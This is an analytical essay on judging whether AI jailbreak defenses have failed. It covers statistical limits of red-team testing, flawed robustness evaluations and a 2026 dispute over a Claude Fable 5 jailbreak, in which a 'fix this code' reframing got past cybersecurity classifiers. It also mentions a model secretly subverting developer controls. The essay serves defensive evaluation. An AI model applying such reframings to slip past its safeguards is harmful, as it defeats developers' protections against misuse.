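A more serious difficulty for AI is that researchers can be wrong about whether a defense has been broken, whereas Herley assumes we recognize a bad outcome when we see one. In 2018, a well-known paper reported that Stochastic Activation Pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of an image classifier, gave no protection. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that the attackers had tested a faulty copy of the defense. Carlini, who wrote the copy, had left out a step in which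 the defense averages its answers over many runs. The published attack mostly failed against the correct version. A new attack then cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, which confirmed the 2018 verdict two years after it was published on faulty evidence.

Herley's asymmetry is strongest for claims with no time limit or threat model. If a claim specifies who attacks, how often and for how long, failed attacks can be evidence for it.

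### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*, which lay behind FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate: after n failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 failed attempts, the limit is 3 in 100,000.

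At a success rate of 3 in 100,000, another 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even if every attack in a test fails, a second test of the same size might still be likely to break the defense.

Medical researchers often use the rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for AI as well. If a judge misses a third of successful attacks, as FAR.AI's did for biology, the limit after 100,000 recorded failures rises from 3 to 4.5 in 100,000.

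The rule's assumptions are a bigger problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that adaptive attacks need not be independent or have a fixed chance of success. Suppose the bookshop's back door has a lock with six dials, which gives a million combinations. A tester who tries 100,000 random combinations will probably fail, and the rule will correctly put a random guess's success rate below 3 in 100,000. But if each dial clicks faintly at the right digit, a thief who notices needs at most 60 tries. A chatbot's partial answers and varying refusals can help an attacker in much the same way.

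Attackers also share methods, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If 1,000 testers make 100 attempts each, but they all use the same 20 tricks from an online forum, they have tested only 20 tricks. Assuming that a trick either works or doesn't, 20 failures show only that fewer than about 14% of such tricks work.

Finally, the rule covers only attackers like the ones in the sample. The 3,000-hour bounty that produced no universal jailbreak suggests that people like its participants, working under its rules, would find fewer than about one per 1,000 hours. Most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested had also stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests. A sample would have to include nearly every possible attack to come close to a proof, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 messages of just 20 tokens.

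### Whether the attack was strong enough

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. Both the proof and the evaluation are meant to show that something is impossible, and both are easy to get wrong. Finding an error is enough to refute a proof, even if the theorem turns out to be true. Critics of a defense, however, usually had to produce a working attack before anyone accepted that it was broken. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that showing the evaluation was too weak should be enough, because the starting assumption should be that a defense doesn't work.

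Comparing evaluations to proofs makes evaluations look slightly stronger than they are, because a correct proof settles the question permanently, whereas even a flawless evaluation covers only the attacks somebody tried.

To find weak evaluations, Zimmermann and colleagues plant a weakness and check whether the attack finds it. Their check is for image classifiers, where an attacker may alter each image only up to a fixed limit:

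1. Make many altered copies of an image, some well within the limit and some exactly at it.
2. Keep most of the classifier, but replace its last layer with one trained to tell these two groups apart.
3. The new classifier now gives the original image one label and the copies at the limit another, so at least one permitted alteration is certain to change its answer.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier and count how often it finds such an alteration.
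5. Try random alterations too, to make sure that the planted weakness isn't too easy to find.

An attack passes the test if it finds the planted weakness in at least 95% of cases. The attacks in 11 of 13 published evaluations failed. One found the weakness in only 4% of cases. The defense it was used to evaluate had a reported accuracy of 60% under attack, which fell to 1% or less after Zimmermann and colleagues corrected an error in the code and let the attack run longer. Another defense was supposed to detect altered images, but the attack in its evaluation was not designed to avoid detection. A better attack reduced that defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

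The two evaluations that passed the check were also flawed, so passing is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the wrong goal. It tried to change whatever answer the classifier gave, which sometimes meant correcting a mistake. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses also failed the check, so failing it doesn't prove that an attack is useless.

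The bookshop's owner could use the same idea by planting a phrase that makes the chatbot reveal an ending. If the hired tester doesn't find it, the tester's failure to find other weaknesses means very little. It would be hard, though, to plant something about as difficult to find as a real weakness. Carlini, who helped design the 2022 check, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he could find out in two days whether an image defense worked. He said he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model, where the attacker's goal is much harder to define.

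Testers can at least check whether an automated attacker is competent by running it against weaker models. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the attacker that never beat Gemini 4 Argon beat an older model most of the time. Its failure against Argon still didn't show that Argon was safe, because a better attacker sometimes succeeded.

### Sabre and its repairs

Sabre is a defense for image classifiers, and a leading security conference accepted it for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, argued that its published results couldn't be right. They showed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits even when an attacker could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. That attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and no classifier can then do better than about 10% on ten digits. Sabre also appeared more accurate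 under attack (94%) than without one (83%).

Carlini found the cause in the evaluation code. An attack of this type calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. When part of a defense makes that impossible, attackers substitute an approximation. Sabre's evaluation used the approximation where it shouldn't have, which weakened the attack. When Carlini corrected the one line responsible, without changing the defense, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

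The authors replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and they issued a new version with a component that the paper hadn't described, which rounded off pixel values. The evaluation had left out the approximation that the attack now needed, so another one-line change broke the defense. The authors said that this repair was incomplete too. About two months later they supplied a third version with much larger changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

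According to Carlini, the authors explained the higher accuracy under attack by saying that Sabre removes noise from images. Carlini replied that leaving the images unchanged would then have been a stronger attack than the one they used. The authors also said that the added components weren't fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepts that released code can have bugs, but thinks the paper should have described the new component if the defense needs it, and that the original defense should have withstood attack if it doesn't.

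Readers of a security paper want to know whether the whole defense works, even though the authors may be right that the component had little to do with their main idea. A lock won't keep a door shut without its screws, though they aren't what makes its design clever.

### When a repaired defense needs a new test

A test result applies to the version that testers attacked. If a repair only makes the code match the published description, the claim stays the same and testers can rerun their attacks. If the repair adds a component, as Sabre's repairs did, the earlier results describe a different system, and testers have to design an attack against the new one. Showing that the repaired version stops the attack that prompted the repair is not enough, because that attack is a single fixed test that wasn't designed for the new version.

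The same rule protects defenders. The 2018 attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning broke a version that the defense's designers had never proposed, so it didn't refute their claim. Without some such rule, authors could answer every break by adding a new component, and nothing could refute the claim that their defense works.

While developing Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. They recommend having people regularly attack the updated system, because a defense developed using only artificial tests may fit only those tests. Repairs can also damage things that worked before. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed jailbreaks so that researchers can fix them by altering a model's internal activity and measure the side effects.

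### Claims about repair time

The developer of a hosted service can instead claim that it will close any hole quickly. It might add a filter, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. The test of such a claim is how long a bypass keeps working, so a single bypass doesn't refute it.

Suppose attackers need s days on average to find a new jailbreak after the developer blocks the last one, and each jailbreak works for w days. The service is then open to attack for a share of the time equal to

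w / (s + w)

If finding a jailbreak takes 30 days (s) and blocking it takes one day (w), the share is about 3%. If blocking it also takes 30 days, the share is 50%. Halving the repair time reduces the share as much as doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak, and may be much easier. Neither change helps if the first use of a jailbreak does all the harm.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of an attack. The defender received one successful attack from each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the defender used them to retrain a filter that screens requests. Averaged over three models, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. It fell by a factor of more than 15 for variants the defender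 hadn't seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. At those ratios, an attack that used to work 60% of the time would work less than 0.25% of the time, or less than 4% if it were an unseen variant. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Some repair methods worked much better than others. Filters that looked for patterns in the text did well against the original strategies but much worse against the variants. Generating more imitations improved the retrained filter a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them improved it only modestly.

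These results show that a developer can generalize from one example of a jailbreak, but not how quickly the developer would find that example. Peng and colleagues assume that somebody has already recognized the jailbreak, perhaps by reviewing conversations afterwards. They also prepared the variants in advance, so nobody adapted their attacks to the retrained filter, and a determined attacker might succeed more than 4% of the time.

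A developer who promises a repair time also has to specify when that time starts. "We block every jailbreak within a day of learning about it" is easy to check against a log. Users would prefer the time to start when an attacker discovers the jailbreak, but the developer can't observe that moment, and a criminal group has a strong incentive to keep its jailbreak secret for months.

### Copies that nobody can update

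The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Even owners who would benefit from an update often don't install it. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-connected servers running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own computer. For five known security flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with outdated versions had upgraded in place by February 2026. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and for each flaw, at least 882 new addresses had appeared with already outdated versions.

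Those updates would have protected the servers' owners, whereas an update to a model's refusal training protects other people from the person who has the copy. Someone who wants the model to answer dangerous questions will keep the old version, so rapid response can't reduce w, the time a jailbreak keeps working, for copies that attackers already have.

Published data has the same problem. Some people make tiny changes to their photos before posting them, to stop face recognition systems from learning what they look like. If the method turns out to be weak, they can protect later photos better, but anyone who saved an old one can attack it at any time or wait for a better recognition system. The protection has to withstand every attack invented for as long as the person wants to avoid being recognized, and no test before posting can establish that it will.

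## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The developer of a hosted model can repair it or withdraw it, and Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, it withdrew the model three days after release because of a government order that followed a report of a jailbreak. It brought the model back on July 1 with a new classifier. While the model was unavailable, officials, security experts and the company argued about whether its safeguards had failed, often using "failed" to mean different things.

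According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Those safeguards were essentially all that kept the public from using Mythos 5's capabilities.

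### The order gave no reason

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order on June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that the order forbade Anthropic, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

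Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals and did not identify any such use. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, handles such assessments.

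The official record therefore shows what the government ordered, but not what would have counted as a failure of the safeguards. We have to rely on the parties' statements for that.

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic later said that the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. How Amazon's findings reached the White House is unclear. In *The Once and Future Fable 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays an anonymous source's claim that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. He also cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's chief executive had discussed only broader concerns about AI.

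Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, gives the most detailed description of the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code", and in several manual steps they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris says this isn't a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

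On June 12, Anthropic said that the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris's account may be consistent with this, because a script that checks whether a flaw is gone often works by trying to trigger it, so a defender's test can also show an attacker how to exploit the flaw.

This evidence is limited because Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls, but Moussouris says the colleagues who signed an open letter with her hadn't yet seen the report. Their support is therefore much weaker evidence about what Amazon found than about what such models can generally do.

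### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X the day after the order, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

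The argument behind this is serious. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release and, according to Sacks, had lobbied for the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. It could sell the same model to the public only because of the guardrails. If those guardrails don't hold, the reason for allowing the sale is gone, whatever the first people to get past them did. Mowshowitz thinks the government was badly wrong about the facts, but he makes the same point, saying that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape is what matters.

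In this account, Sacks complained that Anthropic knew about a vulnerability and didn't fix it. He was asking the company to repair known flaws, not to build a perfect defense. That standard is awkward for Anthropic because its own strategy relied on shutting down successful attacks quickly.

We have only one side's account of the refusal. Anthropic's two public statements don't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, though the company said the government had given it "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. CNAS writes more cautiously that Anthropic "did not immediately fix" the jailbreak and disable access. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

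### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues, among other things, that the jailbreak gave nobody any new capability. Anthropic reviewed the demonstration and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit involved.

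Another argument is that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic, the government, AISI and outside firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but the users of a popular model could spend far more time trying. If it had 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them spent an hour a day attacking it, that would add up to 1,000 hours every day, though most of those people would be far less skilled than the testers. Anthropic itself expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

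Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it designed its defense accordingly. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest by monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. The company didn't say whether its monitoring had detected the Amazon researchers' work, though the answer would have been a small test of the monitoring.

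Anthropic also explained why getting past a classifier doesn't necessarily unlock anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a *safety margin* around the dangerous ones. A "minor" jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside this margin. In the bookshop, the owner might forbid the chatbot to discuss the last three chapters of any novel, to protect the ending. A customer who gets it to describe the weather in the second-to-last chapter of a murder mystery has broken the rule without learning who the murderer is.

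The safety margin addresses both Moussouris's and Sacks's arguments, since the technique did defeat a block but obtained only material the block was never really meant to protect. However, only the developer knows exactly where the margin ends, so outsiders have to take its word that an answer came from inside it. In early July, Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms that Fable's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. If the two sides had had such a list on June 12, they could at least have checked whether "fix this code" was on it.

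### The experiment that would have helped

The finding that weaker models could do the same thing doesn't fully answer the worry about the bear. Amazon's test code was apparently easy enough for every model Anthropic tried, so the test can't show whether the technique would also have unlocked what only Mythos can do. If a customer tricks the bookshop's chatbot into revealing an ending printed on the back cover, the owner knows that the customer got past the filter, but not whether the trick works on the secret endings.

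Mowshowitz proposed a test using real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it using Fable and the Amazon technique, and the test would compare the result with attempts using the other two models. Any advantage for Fable would be the uplift that the safeguards had failed to prevent. Mowshowitz was confident that there would be none, because the technique leaves the attacker to find the weakness and build the exploit.

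That is plausible, and the published evidence favors Anthropic's view of how much harm this jailbreak could do. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, whose tests covered the flaws in Amazon's report and not the harder ones in Mowshowitz's experiment.

### What each side counted as broken

Nearly everyone in the dispute could have been telling the truth about the same few pages of output:

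| Who | What they said | When a safeguard counts as broken, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Anthropic refused to fix a way into a cyberweapon | When the developer leaves a known hole open |
| Anthropic | Other models can find the same flaws | When a bypass gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Nobody has found a universal jailbreak | When one method unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities |
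| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks are very expensive, and monitoring will catch attacks | When attacks become cheap or go unnoticed |
| Moussouris | Fixing code is a defensive request | When the model does what the safeguard exists to prevent |
| Lutnick's letter | No reason given | Not stated |

Anthropic appears three times, and a company with several standards can usually find one that it meets. But Anthropic said it had laid out this approach when it launched the model, so it didn't invent the standards after the jailbreak. It was also reasonable to hold Anthropic to Sacks's standard. Whether Anthropic failed that standard depends on whether there was a hole worth fixing, which in turn depends on uplift.

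The any-bypass standard also had supporters. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, noted that Fable had guardrails to prevent its use in cyberattacks and that somebody had bypassed them "within days".

### Guardrails that nobody can get around

While Anthropic's staff were in Washington for talks, Axios (quoted by Willison) reported that officials might demand that the company make sure its models "can't be jailbroken", though Axios added that this may be impossible. The alternative, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, was a change in the company's attitude.

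Anthropic had already answered that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt practically all new releases by the leading developers. Taken literally, the rule probably would have that effect, since AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it tested. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, by the security vendor 0DIN, reports that 130 of the jailbreaks in the vendor's catalog worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so its true figure is probably higher. A rule that no jailbreak may work would treat all three models alike, despite the differences in these counts.

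Security experts objected that the demand would also harm defenders. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the open letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter also described Fable's guardrails as already so sensitive that people in the field joked about them. Moussouris argued that removing the ability described in Amazon's report would make the model worse at repairing software.

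The letter helped Anthropic by disputing its claim that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at this work. If Anthropic's claim is true, the guardrails matter a great deal, and Sacks had reason to worry about them. If the experts are right that Mythos isn't special, the guardrails had less to protect, and Anthropic had much less reason to restrict Mythos so tightly.

Other reporting described a more modest government demand. Gadget Review, citing the *Washington Examiner*, wrote that the White House wanted Anthropic to test its own models, patch the jailbreaks it found and tell the government about them, because officials couldn't staff a permanent search themselves. A developer can meet that demand without making a model impossible to jailbreak.

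### The return

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, citing "significant progress" in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

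Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure measures how well the classifier blocks one known attack, not attacks adapted to get around it. The result also falls short of "can't be jailbroken", so the government evidently accepted a fix and commitments short of that standard.

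Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and to some extent this one did. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so someone who repeats the experiment might still get much the same help from the weaker model. The fix makes sense mainly as a precaution against what Fable could do with harder code, but Anthropic had said the report gave no sign of that possibility.

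Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, the body that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had apparently prompted the order. The two positions are compatible only if the Commerce Department considered strong safeguards with one known hole inadequate.

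Mowshowitz thought the jailbreak claim was nonsense, but he still thought Anthropic should have withdrawn the model when officials asked and argued afterward, because a future request might have a better reason behind it. Withdrawing a model temporarily concedes only that the government may have information worth checking, not that a defense is broken. A few days offline could also do much less harm than keeping the model available if the government turned out to be right.

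### A severity scale, and another jailbreak

The dispute did produce a proposal for measuring such things. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). It scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which give a mixed picture of the Amazon technique:

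| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do more than existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many offensive tasks | Unclear from the published accounts |
| Ease of weaponization | Little skill or repetition needed | A simple request, but several manual steps afterward |
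| Discoverability | The technique is widely known | Very high once the press had printed it |

A jailbreak can thus be famous and easy to try but nearly harmless. Much depends on whether a low capability gain keeps the overall score low or the other criteria can outweigh it. Sacks would probably also object that the scale rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do, while the government was worried about what it might do next. Still, the two sides could have used such a scale to argue about one criterion at a time. The scale is a draft by companies whose products it would rate. When Congress asked Kessler about future rules, he pointed to a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models.

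Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have "liberated" it, according to SecurityWeek. On July 24, Pliny reportedly claimed to have a technique that worked on all leading models, including Fable. Such a technique isn't necessarily a universal jailbreak, because it could work on every model while unlocking only one harmless answer from each. Five days later, FAR.AI announced that Fable 5 had held, but this doesn't refute Pliny's claim because FAR.AI tested only the attacks in its own toolkit. To place Pliny's technique on the scale, somebody would have to establish which requests it works on and whether the answers are any better than what a weaker model gives without a jailbreak.

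## How mixed standards distort claims about AI safety

Two people can agree on every fact about a defense and still disagree about whether somebody has broken it. Suppose the bookshop's owner makes customers log in before they can talk to the chatbot. Each attempt to make it reveal an ending has a 1% chance of working. Each failed attempt has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and if the alarm goes off, the owner closes the account at once.

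| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often does a single attempt work? | 1% |
| How often would at least one of 100 attempts work if nobody were watching? | 63% |
| How often does a customer with one account succeed before losing it? | 17% |
| How often does a customer with ten accounts succeed? | 84% |
| How many accounts does an attacker lose per ending, on average? | About 5 |

The 17% is the chance that a success comes before an alarm, calculated as 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05). A customer with ten accounts fails only if all ten fail, which happens about 16% of the time.

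A company selling this chatbot could truthfully advertise that it blocks 99% of attacks, and a critic with a screenshot could just as truthfully report that somebody had bypassed it. The owner could add that attackers usually get caught, since 83% of the accounts that keep trying end up closed. None of the three mentions how easy it is to open a new account, which may matter more than any of this. Losing five accounts is a minor nuisance if opening another takes only an email address, but hardly anyone could replace them if the shop checks passports.

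Davies, the AISI researcher, began the 2025 talk by saying how hard it is to follow the state of jailbreaking from outside. Social media make it look "super easy", some company papers make it look really hard, and as for academia, "who knows". Davies attributed the conflict to real differences between domains, developers and kinds of access. The example of the bookshop's chatbot suggests that the sources also report different things. Even if everyone tested the same model on the same requests, a screenshot would still show that a bypass exists, while a company's paper would typically report a rate or a number of hours, so more testing wouldn't reconcile them.

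### Inferences that need another premise

Most of the confusion comes from taking evidence of one kind as an answer to a question of another kind. Five inferences of this sort are common, and each can be valid if somebody supplies what is missing:

| Inference | Missing premise |
|---|---|
| A bypass exists, so the defense is worthless | Attackers will find the bypass, and one success does most of the harm |
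| The success rate is low, so the defense is safe | Real attackers are no better than the test's, and they won't try often enough to do serious harm |
| Experts needed hours, so attackers will give up | The people who want to do harm would not spend that much effort |
| The developer detects misuse, so it prevents misuse | Somebody acts on the alarm in time, and the attacker can't start again |
| One domain fell, so they all did | The same protection covers every domain |

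Because attackers can bypass the filters that security companies sell, Schulhoff concludes that "guardrails don't work". He points out that the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 has a million zeroes, so nobody could test a filter on all of them. But the number of working attacks is a poor measure of how hard it is to find one. If only one prompt in 10^30 worked, there would still be more working prompts than atoms in the universe, yet someone trying prompts at random would almost certainly never find one. The adaptive attacks that Schulhoff and Nasr's team published are better evidence, since those attackers did find bypasses. Even so, such filters can stop unskilled attackers. One of Schulhoff's readers noted that people are vulnerable to con artists too, but become suspicious after about three failed attempts.

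The opposite mistake is to treat a low attack success rate as proof of safety. According to Schulhoff, some vendors promise that their filters catch 99% of attacks. He doesn't name them, but says that such figures usually come from static tests. Suppose the 99% figure is right. A company that faces 50 attacks a year, each of which could cost it $20, should expect to lose $10. A company that faces 100,000 attacks, any of which could expose its customers' records, should expect 1,000 to succeed. The same filter is probably fine for the first company and a disaster for the second. A low success rate may also not stay low, as Rehberger's attack on Claude Code suggests.

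The step from experts' hours to deterrence is harder to catch, because people rarely state it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* presented AISI's longer attack times as a significant improvement, and quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on "making sure protections are robust". Neither claimed that attackers would give up. But more hours make the public safer only if they stop somebody. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a serious attempt at large-scale harm as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000. To someone prepared to do that, another seven hours is a small addition, and even FAR.AI's $14,000 may be affordable. (This is a little unfair to the defenses, because a novice would need far longer than AISI's experts, and the $30,000 has to pay for everything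 else too.)

Schulhoff also reports that filters did not dissuade people in his live contests, even when the filters took a bit longer to beat. But contestants are a poor guide to how criminals would behave, because they enter for the enjoyment of the difficulty and don't risk arrest.

An example of detection being mistaken for prevention may come in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, will assess at OpenAI. The last is that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", where subversion means a model secretly working against its developer's controls. A favorable finding would be easy to mistake for evidence of prevention, though OpenAI hasn't said it would be. Prevention also requires a monitor to read the reasoning and somebody to respond before the model does damage. The bookshop's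 owner detects and closes 83% of attacking accounts, but an attacker with ten accounts still gets the ending 84% of the time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claimed without support that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain. Two months earlier, Struppek and colleagues had made a similar claim about DeepSeek-V4-Pro with much better support, because they had measured success rates of 98–100% in each domain they tested. Someone who read only the two announcements couldn't tell which one went beyond its data. Generalizing across domains can also make a developer's defenses look stronger than they are. If a company protects biology far better than anything else, as one in Davies's talk did, it would be misleading to quote the biology result as the strength of "our safeguards".

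### Who gains from each standard

Some of these mistakes benefit the people who make them. A paper that announces a broken defense will probably get more readers than one that reports a failed attack, so researchers who attack defenses gain from a generous definition of success. The jailbreak paper that gave its own method 392 tries per request and the older method one is an example. Researchers who propose defenses gain from testing them against weak attacks, which take less work and produce better results. Most of the evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues checked used weak attacks.

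None of this requires dishonesty. Researchers have little reason to look for a bug when an attack fails or succeeds as they hoped. Carlini's attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning succeeded, which may be why the fault in his copy of the defense went uncorrected for two years. He then published the correction himself, so concern for their reputation can also lead researchers to correct their mistakes.

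A security vendor can profit from using both standards in a single sale. In an example Schulhoff calls somewhat speculative, the vendor runs an automated attacker against a customer's chatbot. The attacker finds prompts that make the chatbot misbehave, as such programs practically always do. The alarmed customer then buys the vendor's filter, which supposedly catches nearly all attacks. The vendor has judged the chatbot by whether any bypass exists, but its own filter by a success rate on old prompts. Schulhoff says the vendor's attacker would break the filter too.

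Schulhoff has a financial interest in the subject. He runs a company that offers attack contests, private testing and courses, and his article ends with an advertisement for them. However, he also tells most companies that they don't need to worry about these attacks at all, which goes against that interest.

Developers' own testers also have a conflict of interest. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers who own shares in the company gain if the model goes on sale, and that testers can get bored. They suggest paying outside contractors a bonus for each success, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and making sure nobody on the team owns shares.

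### What a complete claim states

A claim about a defense is complete when a reader can work out what would refute it and why that would matter. For the bookshop, the owner would have to fill in six entries:

| Part of the claim | The owner's version |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer who can't see the chatbot's settings |
| Budget | Ten accounts and a week |
| Tries | As many as the ten accounts allow |
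| Success | The chatbot correctly names the murderer |
| Detection and response | An alarm on 5% of failed attempts, which closes the account at once |
| Threshold | At most 10% of such attackers succeed |

The threshold has to depend on the harm that leaks cause. Suppose 50 people a year try to get an ending, each leak costs the owner $200 in refunds, and the owner can bear to lose $1,000. That allows five leaks, or one for every ten attackers. With ten accounts each, the attackers would get about 42 endings and cost the owner $8,400, so the defense fails badly. If the owner could limit everyone to one account, the attackers would get about eight endings and cost the owner about $1,700, which is still more than the owner can bear.

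Spelling this out also shows the owner what to fix. The monitor currently catches 5% of failed attempts. To meet the threshold, it would have to catch 95% if customers have ten accounts each, but just over 9% if they have one. Checking identities and slightly improving the monitor is therefore probably far easier than building a nearly perfect monitor, which the owner couldn't have learned from "99% blocked".

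Standard severity ratings would supply part of such a claim. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system in November 2026 that grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. Those criteria help define success and the attacker's budget. But they describe a jailbreak that somebody already has, so a developer would still need to estimate how often attackers will find one and how soon anyone will notice.

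### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

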